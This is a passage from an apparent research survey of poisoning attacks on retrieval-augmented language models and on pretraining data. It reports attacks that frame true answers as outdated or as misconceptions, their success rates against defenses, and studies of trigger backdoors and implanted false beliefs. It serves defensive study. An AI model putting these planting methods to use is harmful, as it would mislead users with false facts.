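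These documents made the models agree with the established medical answer much less often, but the models remained robust when the retrieved set also contained helpful documents. They resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than those about other health topics, which Amirshahi and colleagues think may reflect targeted training on that subject. The result fits ClashEval's finding on confidence. Because the rewritten documents mixed reversed claims with subtle ones, the main results don't show which kind did more harm.

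### Checking exact values

A system can compare a retrieved value with a source that outsiders can't edit, such as a drug database or a software vendor's list of security notices. The comparison can be exact because it doesn't depend on the model's imprecise memory. In the drug example, a claim of 45 mg passed the model's own check 84% of the time, but it would fail a comparison with a database that lists 40 mg.

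Matching the database value to the conditions in the question is the hard part. One ClashEval question asks for the maximum daily dose of extended-release oxybutynin in adults with an overactive bladder. If the system looks up the dose for the ordinary tablet or for children, it may reject a correct document or accept a false one. It also has to recognize that 0.04 g and 40 mg are the same. If the database has the right value, the system can answer from it and use the documents only for the explanation.

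Trusted sources don't cover most facts, and these gaps cause false alarms. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) describes a system that checked requests against documents from reliable sources before Llama-3.3-70B responded. The system sharply reduced the misinformation the model produced, but it also rejected true claims when the evidence was ambiguous or incomplete. An outdated reference causes a similar problem, because a true document with an updated figure looks false.

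Other documents can also expose a false claim that is close to the truth. RobustRAG's keyword count treats 40 and 45 as different words, so one planted page counts only once for its number, even if that number is nearly right. Defenses that compare meanings may count the two answers as agreeing. In ClashEval, adding four more documents on the same question cut the share of false claims that GPT-4o adopted from 58% to 38%, and Claude Opus's share from 29% to 24%. However, when the correct document was among the five, Opus's accuracy was 84%, compared with 94% when it read that document alone.

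A system with no outside source can still compare the model's confidence with and without the document. Wu and colleagues kept whichever answer had the higher probability relative to other answers of its kind. For GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 62% to 75%. The share of answers in which it wrongly followed the document fell from 30% to 11%, while the share in which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2% to 9%. The method would help least against a false claim that is close to the model's own belief and concerns a fact the model is unsure of, because the model's own answer has a low probability there too.

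The size of the disagreement is a poor guide to which side is wrong. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, measured how far a document shifted Llama-3.1-8B's predictions when the document was false. The average shift was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, so it carried no information about whom to trust. They argue that a system should instead weigh

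$$\log\frac{P(\text{document right}\mid E)}{P(\text{model right}\mid E)} = \log\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_m} + \log\frac{P(E\mid \text{document right})}{P(E\mid \text{model right})},$$

where $E$ is the evidence in a particular conflict, and $\rho_c$ and $\rho_m$ are how often the document and the model are right when they disagree.

Pham and Tran built a system along these lines, in which the model states what it knows before it answers and the operator sets an estimate of how often documents are right. In a preregistered test on ClashEval, it beat two earlier methods by 12 and 26 points, but it gained nothing where the model lacked the knowledge. An attacker can also make the operator's estimate wrong for a few chosen questions, since documents may be right 99% of the time across a whole corpus and almost never on those questions.

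## Documents that explain why the known answer is wrong

A near-prior falsehood hardly disagrees with the model. Other attacks disagree openly and give the model a reason to drop its own answer.

### Outdated, overruled or mistaken

CorruptRAG, from Zhang and colleagues' *Practical Poisoning Attacks*, presents the known answer as outdated, relying on the tendency of language models to favor recent information. AuthChain, a 2025 attack, backs the false answer with invented experts or institutions. DenialRAG names the correct answer, calls it a misconception and explains how the supposed mistake arose. Most earlier single-document attacks had avoided mentioning the correct answer, presumably because doing so might prompt the model to recall it. Zhurekbay and colleagues built DenialRAG to test that assumption.

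They removed parts of the document one at a time and reran the attack on four models. On Natural Questions, the full document succeeded 79.0% of the time on average, and without the denial it succeeded 58.5% of the time. The denial also raised the success rate on HotpotQA (from 64% to 77%) and MS MARCO (from 52% to 70%). Cutting the explanation to a single sentence of denial lowered the rate on Natural Questions only to 75.8%, so most of the gain came from the denial itself. A denial that left out the correct answer succeeded 70.8% of the time, so naming that answer helped the attacker.

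### Why true corrections look the same

For decades, textbooks said that humans have 48 chromosomes. In 1956, two researchers published the correct count of 46. A good encyclopedia article about this calls the old figure outdated, explains why earlier researchers miscounted and cites the people who corrected it. A filter that rejected every document that does these things would also reject true corrections like this one.

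Claiming that the answer changed recently also weakens the honest documents. In the earlier odds illustration, suppose the reader starts at 9 to 1 for the truth and reads one planted document and four honest ones, each with a factor of 3. The odds come to 729 to 3, so the truth is practically certain. If the reader accepts that the answer changed recently, the four honest documents no longer count, because older pages would give the old answer either way, and the odds fall to 9 to 3. If the reader decides that its own memory also comes from those older pages, the odds become 1 to 3, and the truth has a probability of only 25%. A careful reader would also consider how rarely such claims are true.

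One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments fits this account. Adding more correct documents to the Natural Questions corpus cut the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG document from 69% to 14%, but cut CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%. Prompt-injection detectors didn't help either, because CorruptRAG's documents contain no command. One detector caught 95% of planted commands but only 10% of the CorruptRAG documents, and it flagged 20% of the clean ones.

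### One document against eight models

An August 2026 study by Zhurekbay and colleagues compared DenialRAG with four other single-document attacks on eight models and three datasets, with 100 questions for each combination. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three datasets and omits the fifth attack, which orders the model to give the false answer. The cheaper models are Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The frontier group is the three GPT models shown and DeepSeek-V4-flash.

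| Attack | Case for the false answer | Cheaper models | Frontier models | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG | Plain assertion | 55% | 43% | 34% | 54% | 41% |
| AuthChain | Authorities support it | 74% | 49% | 52% | 63% | 38% |
| DenialRAG | The known answer is a misconception | 84% | 53% | 52% | 69% | 40% |
| CorruptRAG | The known answer is outdated | 77% | 65% | 46% | 84% | 79% |

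Every attack was weaker on the frontier models, and DenialRAG lost the most, about 30 points. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can more easily check a document against its own knowledge when the document names the correct answer. On GPT-5.5, the denial and the invented authorities worked no better than a plain assertion.

CorruptRAG lost only 12 points, and on GPT-5.5 it succeeded about twice as often as the other attacks. Even when a model has learned an answer well, its training data can't show whether the answer has changed since training ended.

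The other GPT results don't fit the idea that newer models resist because they have stronger priors. GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's answer more often than the older GPT-4o under all four attacks. Under CorruptRAG, it did so 84% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-4o. Perhaps GPT-5.2 relies more on retrieved text. The study can't settle this because it doesn't report how each model answered without documents.

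Zhurekbay and colleagues may have overcounted these successes because they scored responses by string matching, which can count a response that rejects the false claim as a success. Documents that contain both answers probably lead to more of these responses, which would inflate the figures for DenialRAG and CorruptRAG more than the figure for PoisonedRAG.

Results for the same attack also differ between studies. Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 85% to 89% for a version of CorruptRAG on GPT-4o, while Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 36% to 57%. The later study kept only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, which may explain part of the gap.

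### Five defenses against one document

Zhurekbay and colleagues then tested five defenses on six of the models. Two of the defenses are simple. "Paraphrase" rewords the question before the search, and InstructRAG tells the model to be skeptical of what it reads. The table gives DenialRAG's success rates on Natural Questions.

| Model | No defense | Paraphrase | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
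| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 78% | 86% | 53% | 17% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 72% | 81% | 50% | 18% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 76% | 46% | 48% | 12% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 64% | 18% | 41% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 55% | 19% | 36% | 15% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60% | 52% | 28% | 26% | 8% | 62% |

RobustRAG was the best defense in many cases, as expected when voting is used against a single planted document. It also made the attacks' success rates similar. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the five attacks succeeded 50% to 89% of the time without a defense and 16% to 20% of the time against RobustRAG. The planted document argues that the other sources are wrong, but under RobustRAG the model reads it alone, with no other sources to discredit.

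RobustRAG was weaker on HotpotQA, where DenialRAG succeeded 26% to 42% of the time with five of the six models. This is probably because a model often can't answer those questions from one unpoisoned passage alone.

AstuteRAG has the model weigh the documents against a passage it writes from memory. With this defense, the rate at which models gave the attacker's answer ranged from 8% for GPT-5.2 to 77% for Mistral-7B. Stronger priors don't seem to fully explain this range, because AstuteRAG didn't help DeepSeek-V4-flash at all, and GPT-5-mini gave the attacker's answer 68% of the time. With InstructRAG's skeptical instructions, GPT-5-mini did so only 18% of the time. The model knew the same things in both tests, so the difference must come from how each procedure made it use that knowledge.

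The attacks often succeeded against TrustRAG. With GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, all five still succeeded at least 60% of the time. TrustRAG's cluster filter usually misses a lone document, and most of these documents give the model a reason to distrust its own knowledge. But TrustRAG also did poorly against PoisonedRAG, which simply asserts the wrong answer. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a single PoisonedRAG document succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 18% in Zhou and colleagues' own test of TrustRAG, so the two studies may have run the defense differently.

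The study doesn't report how often the defended systems answered correctly, so RobustRAG's low rates could come with many refusals and other wrong answers. The study also didn't test whether the defenses reject accurate documents that correct the model, which is the main risk of making a system more skeptical.

### Combining an update with authorities

*ToxicRAG* (September 2026) combines the two arguments. Its single document acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it and names several institutions that supposedly agree. In tests on four small open models, the attack succeeded on 86–91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74–80% from HotpotQA and 61–63% from MS MARCO. Its success rate was 0 to 11 points higher than that of the best older attack, usually AuthChain.

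The lower figures on MS MARCO seem to come from the search. It returned the planted document for at most 66% of those questions, so the models gave the false answer nearly every time they received the document. Asking for 5 or 25 institutions instead of 15 made little difference.

The comparison with older attacks is weak evidence, because each figure comes from one run and the attacks may have faced different questions. The corpora were also tiny. For Natural Questions, the system searched about 120 clean passages and 100 planted ones, so the planted documents had almost no competition. The same language model wrote the planted documents and judged whether they had worked. The study tested no defenses.

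### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model works through the evidence in writing before it answers, which might help it detect a false argument. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AdversarialCoT* with a single planted document containing a chain of reasoning toward the false answer, written in a style similar to the target model's own.

The attack succeeded on 66–75% of questions with DeepSeek-R1, 71–80% with Qwen3 and 52–71% with GLM4.5, across Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The researchers checked every outcome by hand, so these figures avoid the problem with string matching.

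Song and colleagues also compared a 7-billion-parameter model with a version trained to reason. A planted command to ignore the other documents succeeded 65% of the time on the ordinary model and 32% on the reasoning one. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell only from 58% to 51%, and the new attack's rose from 72% to 74%. In this pair of models, training to reason made the model less likely to follow planted commands but hardly reduced how often false evidence misled it.

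The attacker needs more access than in the DenialRAG study. They query the target system, see its reasoning and the documents it retrieved, and revise the planted document up to three times. Without revisions, the success rate was between 21% and 47%. Documents built for one model worked less well on another in 15 of 18 tests, with drops of up to 65%. A system that hides its reasoning would give this attacker less information, though Song and colleagues didn't test that.

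### When real evidence contradicts the planted document

Most questions in these tests have few honest documents that state the answer. Fact-checking should be harder to attack, because the system judges a claim against sources that directly support or refute it. In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to reverse the verdicts of fact-checking systems with short passages that read like news reports. The attacker refines each passage against a stand-in fact-checker that is also given genuine evidence for the other side. They tested 100 claims from each of four benchmarks, covering general, health, science and climate topics.

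When GPT-4o read ten passages and one was planted, the attack reversed 21% to 48% of verdicts, depending on the benchmark. With five planted, it reversed 59% to 82%. Wu and colleagues report an average of 86% across 11 models, but that figure appears to come from tests with five planted passages and only five retrieved. Nearly all the planted passages reached the model, leaving little or no genuine evidence. With ten passages retrieved, the averages were 80% for open models, 67% for reasoning models and 65% for commercial ones. Wu and colleagues say reasoning models were more vulnerable than the other groups. These averages don't show that, although the reasoning models weren't clearly safer either.

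The study also gives the most direct evidence on how the strength of the model's prior affects the attack. Wu and colleagues sorted claims by whether the model's verdict from memory, its verdict with clean documents and the correct verdict agreed. The attack succeeded on 52% of claims when all three agreed, 75% when the model's two verdicts differed and 98% when neither memory nor the documents could settle the claim. A firm prior backed by genuine evidence therefore gave only partial protection. These tests seem to have used five planted passages among ten, since the 63% success rate reported for unsorted claims matches that setting.

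Voting did worse here than in the DenialRAG study. Wu and colleagues report that a majority vote over separately read passages often increased the attack's success, especially on the science claims. Grouping the passages and scoring each group, much as AstuteRAG does, worked better, but some attacks still succeeded. The difference between the studies is probably due to the number of planted passages, since RobustRAG was tested against only one. Many genuine passages may also be relevant to a scientific claim without settling it alone, so they would not count in the vote.

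A software agent that searches repeatedly and reflects on what it finds did no better. The attack's success rate against it rose from 37–65% to 88–94% as the number of planted passages grew. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the agent's tendency to reach a confident answer when it could have withheld judgment.

### Checking dates and citations outside the document

A claim that an answer changed, or that an institution endorses a new one, gives a system more to check than a plain assertion does. The system could find out whether the named institution published the statement, whether an official record shows the change, and when the page first appeared, but it has to use sources the attacker can't write to. The attacker wrote the document's date and citations, so reading them more carefully adds little. When Wu and colleagues ran their planted passages through a classifier trained to detect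 fake news from its text, it labeled nearly all of them as real.

None of these studies tested defenses that check information beyond a document's text. Wu and colleagues say that their attack covers only text, while real fact-checking systems also use the source, publisher and timestamp. *ToxicRAG* also leaves testing defenses that trace a document's origin to future work.

Suppose, hypothetically, that such a check confirms 80% of genuine updates and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. The reader in the earlier example, who accepted the story and gave the known answer a 25% chance, runs the check and finds no confirmation. That result is 95% likely if the update is false and 20% likely if it is genuine, so the odds for the known answer become 0.95 to 0.60, a probability of 61%. The known answer is again more likely than the update, but not by much. If the check wrongly confirms the false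 update, the known answer's probability drops to about 2%.

Gaps and delays in the trusted records limit this check, as they limit checks of exact values. If the system looks up the citation in the same corpus, it may find a second planted document. An attacker can also cite a real publication that doesn't support the claim, so the system has to confirm that the publication exists and read it. The system can't trace a denial that names no source, and in Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests even a one-sentence denial was nearly as effective as the full explanation.

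Timestamps from the operator's own records are harder to fake than dates written on a page. The system could use them to flag a new document that contradicts an answer many older ones share. True corrections also arrive as new documents, so the system should investigate a flagged document rather than delete it. Until it finds confirmation, it could give the user both answers. It could also require stronger evidence for a new answer about a birthplace, which can't change, than for one about who holds an office.

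## Planting false claims in pretraining data

A defense that checks documents against the model's memory helps the attacker if that memory is false, and an attacker may be able to make it false through the training data. Models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Pretraining poisoning means planting text in that data to change the model's knowledge or behavior.

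### From a web page to the model's parameters

Text planted on a web page can drop out at any step before a model trains on it. A crawler first downloads pages, and many developers use the public archive Common Crawl. Software then extracts the main text, leaving out menus and other clutter. Filters remove spam, pages in the wrong language and low-quality writing, and deduplication removes repeated pages. The model trains on the rest by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example conversations to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This fine-tuning can weaken the effect of any planted text the model trained on.

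Early work on this attack concentrated on sources that datasets were known to use. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2024), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that attackers could buy expired web domains that datasets still pointed to, or time edits to Wikipedia so that its regular snapshots captured them. The estimate that PoisonedRAG cites, that 6.5% of Wikipedia is open to tampering, comes from this work. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for OLMo, an open model. From these figures, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, calculated that edits to Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of that data. (They are a different team from the one behind CorruptRAG.)

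Most pretraining text comes from ordinary websites, though, and earlier studies hadn't followed planted text through the filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, did this for website comments. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}\mid\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered}\mid\text{captured}).$$

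Planted text enters a training corpus only if a crawled page accepts outside text, the text survives extraction, and the page passes the filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how often the first condition holds from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl. To estimate the other two, they replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of pages, so they posted nothing on live sites. They then ran the pages through tools used to build Dolma 3, a public training corpus.

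| Stage | Share that passes |
| --- | --- |
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

The filters accept or reject whole pages, so they usually remove a comment because of the rest of its page. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Deduplication made no difference. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

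They point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). But to reach that figure, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has a comment section, and some sites would block the attempt. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comment software let people post without an account. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so their share of the text would be much smaller than their share of the documents, around 0.006% if a typical document has 1,000 tokens.

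Advertisements also put outside text on other people's sites, but they don't reach the corpus because they appear only after a browser runs the page's scripts. Graf and colleagues found no text ads among more than a million ad slots in the crawl.

### Hidden triggers and changed beliefs

Planted text can give a model a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. It can also change a belief, so that the model gives a false answer to anyone who asks about the subject. Researchers usually measure a belief by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to two answers.

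The best-known result on pretraining poisoning concerns triggers. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The planted documents paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

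The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

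The trigger-phrase experiments didn't test false beliefs, and there is reason to expect beliefs to behave differently. Clean documents presumably never contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of them doesn't contradict the planted ones. But honest documents about a real fact do contradict a false claim, and a larger corpus usually contains more of them. A fixed number of planted documents might still be enough for a claim about something that honest documents hardly mention.

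HalfLife's results also differ between triggers and beliefs. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents, and a trigger for unlocking harmful answers survived in 6.7%. Claims that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3%. Rewriting preserves meaning, so fluent false claims are more likely to survive it than odd strings.

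### How much text it takes to change a belief

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted. They tested one attack that changes beliefs and three that use triggers to make the model write gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on example conversations and then trained them to prefer better responses, as developers do with real chatbots. The gibberish and instruction-repeating attacks persisted through this training, but the harmful-request attack did not measurably persist.

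The belief attack planted conversations about 50 product comparisons, such as HP versus Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons in which the planted answer was always wrong. On test questions absent from the training data, the poisoned models favored the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts, even after the later training. The 7-billion-parameter model generated the claim that California is larger than Texas.

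"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" tested planted beliefs only with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned. It tried lower doses only for the trigger that makes the model output gibberish, which still worked at 0.001%. The 0.1% dose is less extreme than it looks because it covered 100 comparisons. If it was split evenly, each comparison got about a million tokens, compared with the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

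Their models had also learned less than finished ones, since they were trained on about 5% of OLMo's usual data. The clean 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. Planted claims might be less likely to displace true answers in a finished model.

Graf and colleagues tested lower doses with comment-like text that favored Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The table shows how much the planted text increased the share of test comparisons in which the model preferred the promoted company, in percentage points.

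| Parameters | 0.001% planted, before fine-tuning | 0.1% planted, before fine-tuning | 0.001% planted, after | 0.1% planted, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the lowest dose had a larger effect on larger models. Larger models were also trained on more text, so the same percentage meant more planted tokens. This suggests that the absolute number of planted tokens matters for beliefs too. A dose of 0.01% gave the 65-million-parameter model about 260,000 planted tokens, and 0.001% gave a 709-million-parameter model about 284,000. Their shifts were similar (9.5 and 11.1 points), although the larger model was trained on 11 times as much text. Another such pair fits less well, since with 500,000 to 600,000 planted tokens, a 150-million-parameter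 model shifted by 16.0 points and the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11.2.

This is weak evidence for a fixed number. The clean models preferred the promoted company only 52% to 55% of the time, so the planted text had almost no existing preference to overcome. The smaller amount, 260,000 tokens, also equals about 5,000 comments of the length that HalfLife used. Fine-tuning then removed most of the effect in the larger models.

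None of the studies described here shows that a small, fixed number of documents can change a belief during pretraining. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 is therefore weak evidence of how many false documents it would take to make a model get a fact wrong. Graf and colleagues use it to estimate that an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and a million web pages. Their estimate also assumes that a short comment has as much effect as one of Souly and colleagues' documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens.

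The two teams got different results on how much later training helps. Zhang and colleagues still found a consistent bias after two rounds of later training, in models up to 7 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues found that the effect nearly vanished at 1.3 billion parameters, even though their highest dose devoted tens of millions of tokens to one comparison. The teams used different fine-tuning conversations and different mixes of planted claims, and neither tested which of these differences mattered.

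### Updating a trained model with false text

Developers often update a model by continuing its pretraining on newer text. This gives an attacker a second chance to plant false claims, since the update is much smaller than the original corpus and the model trains on the planted text last.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested this on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 questions with well-established answers and paired each answer with a plausible false one, such as "tiger" instead of "cheetah" for the fastest-running animal. They wrote both versions in the style of news, forum posts, encyclopedias and other sources, and trained the models on nothing else. They varied only the ratio of false to true text.

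| False share of the update | Questions answered with the false claim |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

In the detailed results, more than 55% of answers flipped only when at least 90% of the text was false, although the abstract gives the range as "50–100%". When true and false text were equally common, the models gave the false answer to fewer than a third of the questions, probably because their original training still favored the truth. At every share of false text, about 25% to 35% of responses gave neither answer, so the false text mostly replaced correct answers with false ones and did little to make the models less certain.

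A model usually kept its answer through much of the training and then switched to the false one within a short stretch. With only false text, the change appeared after about 1,000 training steps, which Churina and colleagues equate to roughly 100,000 tokens, though their stated settings imply about a million. Early on, the models could defend a false answer with a fluent explanation, but later the explanations broke down into repetition. When asked the same questions in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before, but they shifted more toward unclear responses than toward the planted ones.

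Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether a model that gives a false answer also acts on it. They trained eight models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, on statements such as one naming Berlin as the capital of France, with 1,000 statements per country. They trained matched control models on the same text with the true capitals. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the true and false capitals, and had it play a guessing game in which it answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital is among four named cities. A fixed rule uses the answers to pick one of eight cities.

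| Model | Direct preference for the false capital | Game picks the false capital, control → poisoned | Game accuracy, control → poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 7% → 21% | 57% → 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 1% → 3% | 96% → 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 3% → 13% | 88% → 62% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 96% | 3% → 6% | 84% → 79% |

Nearly every direct comparison favored the false capital, but the game selected it much less often. Accuracy in the game still dropped, because the fixed rule can produce a third city when the answers are mixed. A defense such as AstuteRAG would probably get the false answer, because it has the model write out its own knowledge, which is closer to the direct question than to the game.

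These figures give the smallest dose of false statements that implanted a belief in the studies covered here. With 500 statements per country, the two smaller models tested each still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. With 1,000, they favored the false one nearly every time. The dose is small because each statement was a single sentence. But the models were trained on these statements in a late update that never stated the true capital, so the result can't be applied to pretraining from scratch.

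The damage was harder to repair than to cause. In one set of Qwen models, more training on text that left out the affected countries increased the number of answers that began with the false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. Training on the true capitals restored the correct direct answer in 96% to 100% of comparisons. But in the game, where guessing would score 12.5%, the corrected models that had read false statements in place of true ones scored 10.8%. Those that had read false statements alongside true ones scored 82.7%, and clean models given the same correction scored 88.4%.

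### How deeply a model holds an implanted claim

A model might repeat an implanted claim without relying on it, or drop it when someone objects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured this with Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in the pretraining experiments. They implanted one false claim at a time by fine-tuning the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then tested 24 claims in four groups:

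- Egregious: gravity follows an inverse cube law.
- Subtle: Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Plausible recent events from before the model's training ended, such as a golfer's decision about which tour to join.
- Events after training ended, which nothing in the training data contradicts.

They tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it kept the claim under pressure, and whether its internal state for the claim resembled its state for true statements. For a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, the related tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

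The claims mostly passed the first two tests, except for the egregious ones. The models used them in related tasks and kept them even when a prompt told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. When another model pointed out contradictions for four turns, the models often defended the claims with details from the invented documents. Letting a reasoning model think longer hardly changed its answers.

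The egregious claims were brittle. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers caught most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after training and three of the five about earlier events.

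They also compared this training with a system prompt that asserted the claim. The prompted model used the claim in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. The model reads retrieved documents before it answers, just as it reads a prompt, so the comparison suggests that a claim planted in training may withstand correction better than one planted in the retrieval corpus. However, half of the training documents were devoted to one claim, a far higher share than an attacker could expect in pretraining.

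### Well-documented and obscure facts

A false claim should be easier to plant when few honest documents contradict it. Slocum and colleagues cite research suggesting that models resolve conflicts in their training data partly by how often each claim appears and partly by favoring sources that look trustworthy. If an attacker gets 250 false documents into a training corpus, they make up 0.25% of the documents on that question when 100,000 honest documents state the true answer, but 96% when only ten do. A bigger corpus adds honest documents about widely covered facts but perhaps none about obscure ones.

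In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers planted false medical claims in The Pile, a widely used training corpus, and trained models on it. Clinicians reviewed the output without knowing which model wrote it, and the researchers found that even a small amount of misinformation could produce harmful models. In their count of medical terms in The Pile, depression, strokes and blood pressure appeared most often, while the names of specific drugs were among the rarest terms. A false claim about a rarely mentioned drug therefore competes with fewer accurate passages.

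Slocum and colleagues' results partly support this reasoning, since claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the hardest to implant firmly. But their groups of claims differ in both plausibility and how much text covers them, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Churina and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with their models shifting more on concrete, common facts than on specialized or time-specific ones. The difference may come from the setup. When an update consists entirely of the test questions, accurate text from the original training has little influence, so its quantity may matter less. The false answers also differed, and a model may adopt "tiger" or "ball" more easily than an unusual year. With only 52 questions, a few unusual ones could also account for much of the pattern.

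Planting text in training data can also give the model a confident false answer to an obscure question that it otherwise could not answer reliably. A rule that makes the model decline when its prior is weak would then allow it to answer.

### Filtering and fact-checking the training text

Ordinary filters reduce the amount of planted text but are poor at telling it from honest text. HalfLife's filters removed about 94% of the pages with planted comments and nearly 93% of those with real ones. One planted comment, which claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic because the filter rates writing and does not check facts. Zhang and colleagues expect belief attacks to get past most filters for the same reason, while filters for toxic or unpredictable text might catch some of the trigger attacks.

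Graf and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, filters based on where text came from. A developer could strip comments before training or filter them more strictly, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare snapshots of a page to find recently added text. Stripping comments would block the route they studied, but attackers could still edit Wikipedia or publish on their own websites, including networks such as the Pravda sites.

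Fact-checking every document is harder. Suppose one document in 100,000 contains a planted claim, and a checker catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of honest documents. Then only about one flagged document in 1,100 is planted. There would be too many flagged documents to review, but a developer might delete them all, which would remove about 1% of the corpus and cut 250 planted documents to 25. The honest documents lost would include many that contradict common belief, such as reports of new discoveries. An attacker could also plant ten times as many documents, so that 250 would remain.

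Many planted claims, such as one about which of two companies makes more reliable cars, also have no reference answer to check against. In others, the part that can be checked is correct. Tian and Rizoiu studied Facebook posts that said police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

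After training on the posts, a model claimed arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with one of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight. Tian and Rizoiu then wrote passages that used the correct count, 24, but said "arrests for arson" instead of charges. Models trained on these still claimed arrests in 58% of answers and never described the 24 as charged. A fact-checker that compared the number with police records would have approved those passages.

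Testing the finished model for lost ability doesn't help much to detect planted falsehoods either. Tian and Rizoiu found that accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 4.4 percentage points lower after training on false capitals. It was almost as low after training on true ones, so the falsehoods accounted for at most 0.3 points of the drop.

Alber and colleagues check the model's answers instead of its training data. They compare medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. This doesn't require finding the planted text, and it could also catch false claims that come from retrieved documents. Like other trusted references, the graph can be incomplete or out of date.

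## Poisoning pretraining data and retrieved documents together

A false page on the public web can reach a model twice. A crawler first copies it into a training corpus. After the model's release, a search to answer a question returns the same page or another that makes the same claim. A defense that checks retrieved documents against the model's memory then finds that the two agree.

Under AstuteRAG, both memory and retrieval would appear to support the false answer. TrustRAG could discard the unpoisoned documents before the model answers, because they contradict the planted memory.

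### What training adds to the odds

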